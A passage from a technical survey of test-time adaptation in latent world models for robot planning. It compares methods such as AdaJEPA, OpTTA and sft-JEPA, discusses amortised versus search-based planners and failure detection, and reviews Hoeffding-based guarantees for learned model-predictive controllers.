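The gain of 21 points on new mazes is clear, but the changes under new physics are about as large as the variation between test runs. The frozen model already performed well under the new physics, possibly because it receives the last three frames and can infer from them how the ball moves.

### How much of the gain is a moved goal

*GOALPOST* (Zou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that most of these gains do not come from the updated model learning what actions do under the new conditions. The paper splits the effect of each update into a *shared shift*, which moves the predictions for all candidate plans by the same amount, and a remainder that differs between plans.

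It may seem odd that an identical shift can change which plan is best. Suppose a robot on a line has its goal at 4, and the model predicts that plan A ends at 4 and plan B at 6. The robot chooses A. If the model overestimates every movement's end point by 2, the plans really end at 2 and 4, and B is the right choice. Subtracting 2 from both predictions corrects the decision without changing the difference between the plans. In general, if $\delta$ is the shared shift,

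$$\lVert (\hat z + \delta) - z_g \rVert^2 = \lVert \hat z - (z_g - \delta) \rVert^2,$$

so shifting all the predictions has the same effect as moving the goal the other way.

On the block-pushing task with several shapes, AdaJEPA's update raised success from 34.1% to 59.6%. Applying only the shared shift to the frozen model achieved 94% of that gain, reaching 58.0%. Without the shift, the updated model reached only 33.5%. Random shifts of the same size did not help, and reversing the shift's direction lowered success by 10.7 points. At four times the usual learning rate, the model predicted recorded data clearly less accurately, but planning improved even more.

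Zou and colleagues repeated the test in 32 settings with three world models and two sets of code. Adding the shift to the frozen model helped in all 32. Removing it from the updated model took away most of the gain in 18 settings, while a clear part remained in five. Eight results were too imprecise to classify, and in the last setting separate runs gave conflicting results. The shift is often enough to explain the gain, but is not always the only cause. These results apply to CEM with a cost based on distance to a goal, and may not hold for planners that use a learned reward.

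### Optimistic and slow-fast updates

AdaJEPA learns only from the actions the robot took. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, point out that a model can fit those outcomes and remain wrong about the actions that would reach the goal. Their method, OpTTA, adds the predicted cost of the candidate plans to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}} .$$

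The update changes the model rather than the plans, so the second term favours models in which the goal looks easier to reach. Across eight changed conditions, OpTTA raised success by 13.5 points on average, and AdaJEPA raised it by 6.9. In Two-Room with corrupted images, both methods did worse than the frozen model.

Rewarding optimism can make sense for a robot that acts on its predictions, because it soon observes the real outcome, which the first term then uses to correct the model. A planner that trains only on recordings never gets this correction, so the case for penalising optimism still applies to it. Even for the robot, trying an optimistic plan is reasonable only if a failed attempt does little harm.

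Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, examined whether a robot should keep its corrections from one episode to the next. They found that AdaJEPA mainly tracks a shared error, part of which is specific to the episode. Reusing the previous episode's shift lowered success on an unfamiliar shape to 16.0%, compared with 24.7% for the frozen model.

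Their planner, sft-JEPA, therefore uses two sets of updates. The fast set follows the shared error and resets after each episode, while the slow set accumulates what recurs over many episodes. On the unfamiliar shape, AdaJEPA succeeded in 52.0% of episodes. After learning from 100 earlier episodes, sft-JEPA succeeded in 77.3%. The slow updates also reduced the errors that differ between actions, which AdaJEPA had barely changed.

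### What an updated model changes for an amortised planner

CEM uses an updated predictor at its next decision. GC-IDM never runs the predictor, so the update cannot change its actions. Updating the encoder would change GC-IDM's inputs, possibly for the worse, because the network learned from the old encodings. When conditions change, it seems that a fully amortised planner must be retrained, while a searching planner needs only an updated model. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared a searching planner with a network trained to replace it.

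Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) come closest in *JEPA-TTT*. They changed the physics of LeWorldModel's four tasks in two ways each, for example by delaying the motors, and updated the predictor over 500 episodes while CEM planned with it. The best average score rose from 0.27 with the frozen model to 0.68, on a scale from 0 to 1. This planner also beat a pretrained policy that continued to learn by PPO, a model-free algorithm, for the same 500 episodes, even though only the policy received the true rewards. However, the policy had not learned from the planner, and PPO typically needs a lot of experience, so the comparison favours model updates but does not isolate the effect of amortisation.

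*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for a partly amortised planner. Levy and colleagues trained a world model, a value function and a policy in simulation, then moved them to real robots. The policy proposes some of the candidates for an MPPI search. On the robots, they updated only the part of the model that predicts the next state and froze everything else. Performance improved on two manipulation and two walking tasks with 15 to 30 minutes of real data, while methods that fine-tuned a policy made little progress or got worse. The policy's old proposals can therefore remain useful if a search evaluates them in a corrected model.

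RP1 and LePlanner fall in between. An updated predictor would change the feedback they receive, but they learned to respond to the old predictor's feedback, so their revisions might no longer improve the plan.

Retraining also takes longer than a model update and may need different data. If the physics changed, GC-IDM would need new recordings of successful behaviour, whereas AdaJEPA can learn from any executed action, including a failed push. However, a policy that receives recent frames and has trained under varied physics may infer the new conditions without retraining.

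### Detecting failures and falling back to search

A designer can keep a fast network for ordinary cases and use search when something looks wrong, as Goh and colleagues did with their measure of unusual encodings. If the network takes 0.01 seconds and search takes 5, using search for 2% of decisions gives an average of 0.11 seconds per decision. The robot must still be able to wait 5 seconds whenever it uses search.

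A detector that uses only the current state cannot catch a bad plan that starts from a familiar state. Checking the predicted states does not help much either, because the search has already selected plans whose predictions resemble the goal. Tian and colleagues tried several such measures on Wall and OGBench-Cube. The best one scored 0.63 at separating failed plans from successful ones, where 0.5 is chance.

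Accuracy on held-out data can mislead in the same way. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested rewards learned from preference judgements. One reward model was right on 88% of held-out comparisons, but its scores for the planner's proposals correlated at only 0.07 with the true reward. Designers therefore need to test a model on the plans the planner will propose.

A planner that checks a few proposals is less likely to choose a bad plan because of the world model's errors than one that runs a full search, as in the example with 10 and 300 bad plans. *CriticJEPA* (2026) takes advantage of this by using the world model mainly to judge proposed plans, with only short corrections to them. LeFlow similarly uses rollouts to check proposed plans.

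Falling back to search cannot make up for a faulty world model, because the search relies on the same predictions as the check. A robot in that situation needs a corrected model, or a simple safe action such as stopping.

### Statistical guarantees

Control engineers have developed guarantees for networks that imitate model predictive control. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, proceed as follows:

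1. Design a controller that remains stable and within its limits even if every command is off by up to $\eta$.
2. Train a network to copy this controller.
3. Run the network from $p$ random starting states, and count a run as a success only if the network stays within $\eta$ of the controller the whole way.

If $\tilde\mu$ is the observed success rate and $\mu$ the true one, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart they can be:

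$$P\left( |\tilde\mu - \mu| \ge \varepsilon \right) \le 2 e^{-2p\varepsilon^2}.$$

Hertneck and colleagues tested this on a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% succeeded. Since $\varepsilon$ is 0.87 percentage points at 99% confidence, we can be 99% confident that the true success rate is at least 99%. The network took 3 milliseconds per command, compared with 0.71 seconds for the original controller, but the whole procedure took about 500 hours of computing.

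The guarantee assumes that the reactor equations are correct and that future starting states come independently from the same distribution as the test states, which Hertneck and colleagues spread evenly over the feasible range. If the 1% of starting states that still fail cluster in one corner of that range, a plant that always starts there could fail every time.

Other methods make similar assumptions. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) trains a policy through a model instead of copying a controller. It uses the same inequality and also assumes that starting states are drawn independently from a feasible set. The review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes other methods that use the inequality to bound how often a network breaks its constraints.

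Another approach checks every plan as the system runs. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) cites several such designs, including safety filters and "safety-augmented" networks. Typically, the program simulates the network's plan and accepts it only if it respects all limits and ends in a region where a simple controller is known to be safe. Otherwise, it continues with the rest of the last accepted plan. Because the program checks each case separately, this approach requires no assumption about how often each state occurs. But it needs a safe first plan and a model whose errors stay within known bounds, and learned world models rarely come with such bounds.

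Hoeffding's inequality also applies to success in the real environment, without a model. About 740 independent episodes are enough to estimate any planner's success rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The estimate holds only while new problems come from the same mix as those episodes, so it would not apply to the same table with a wall across it.
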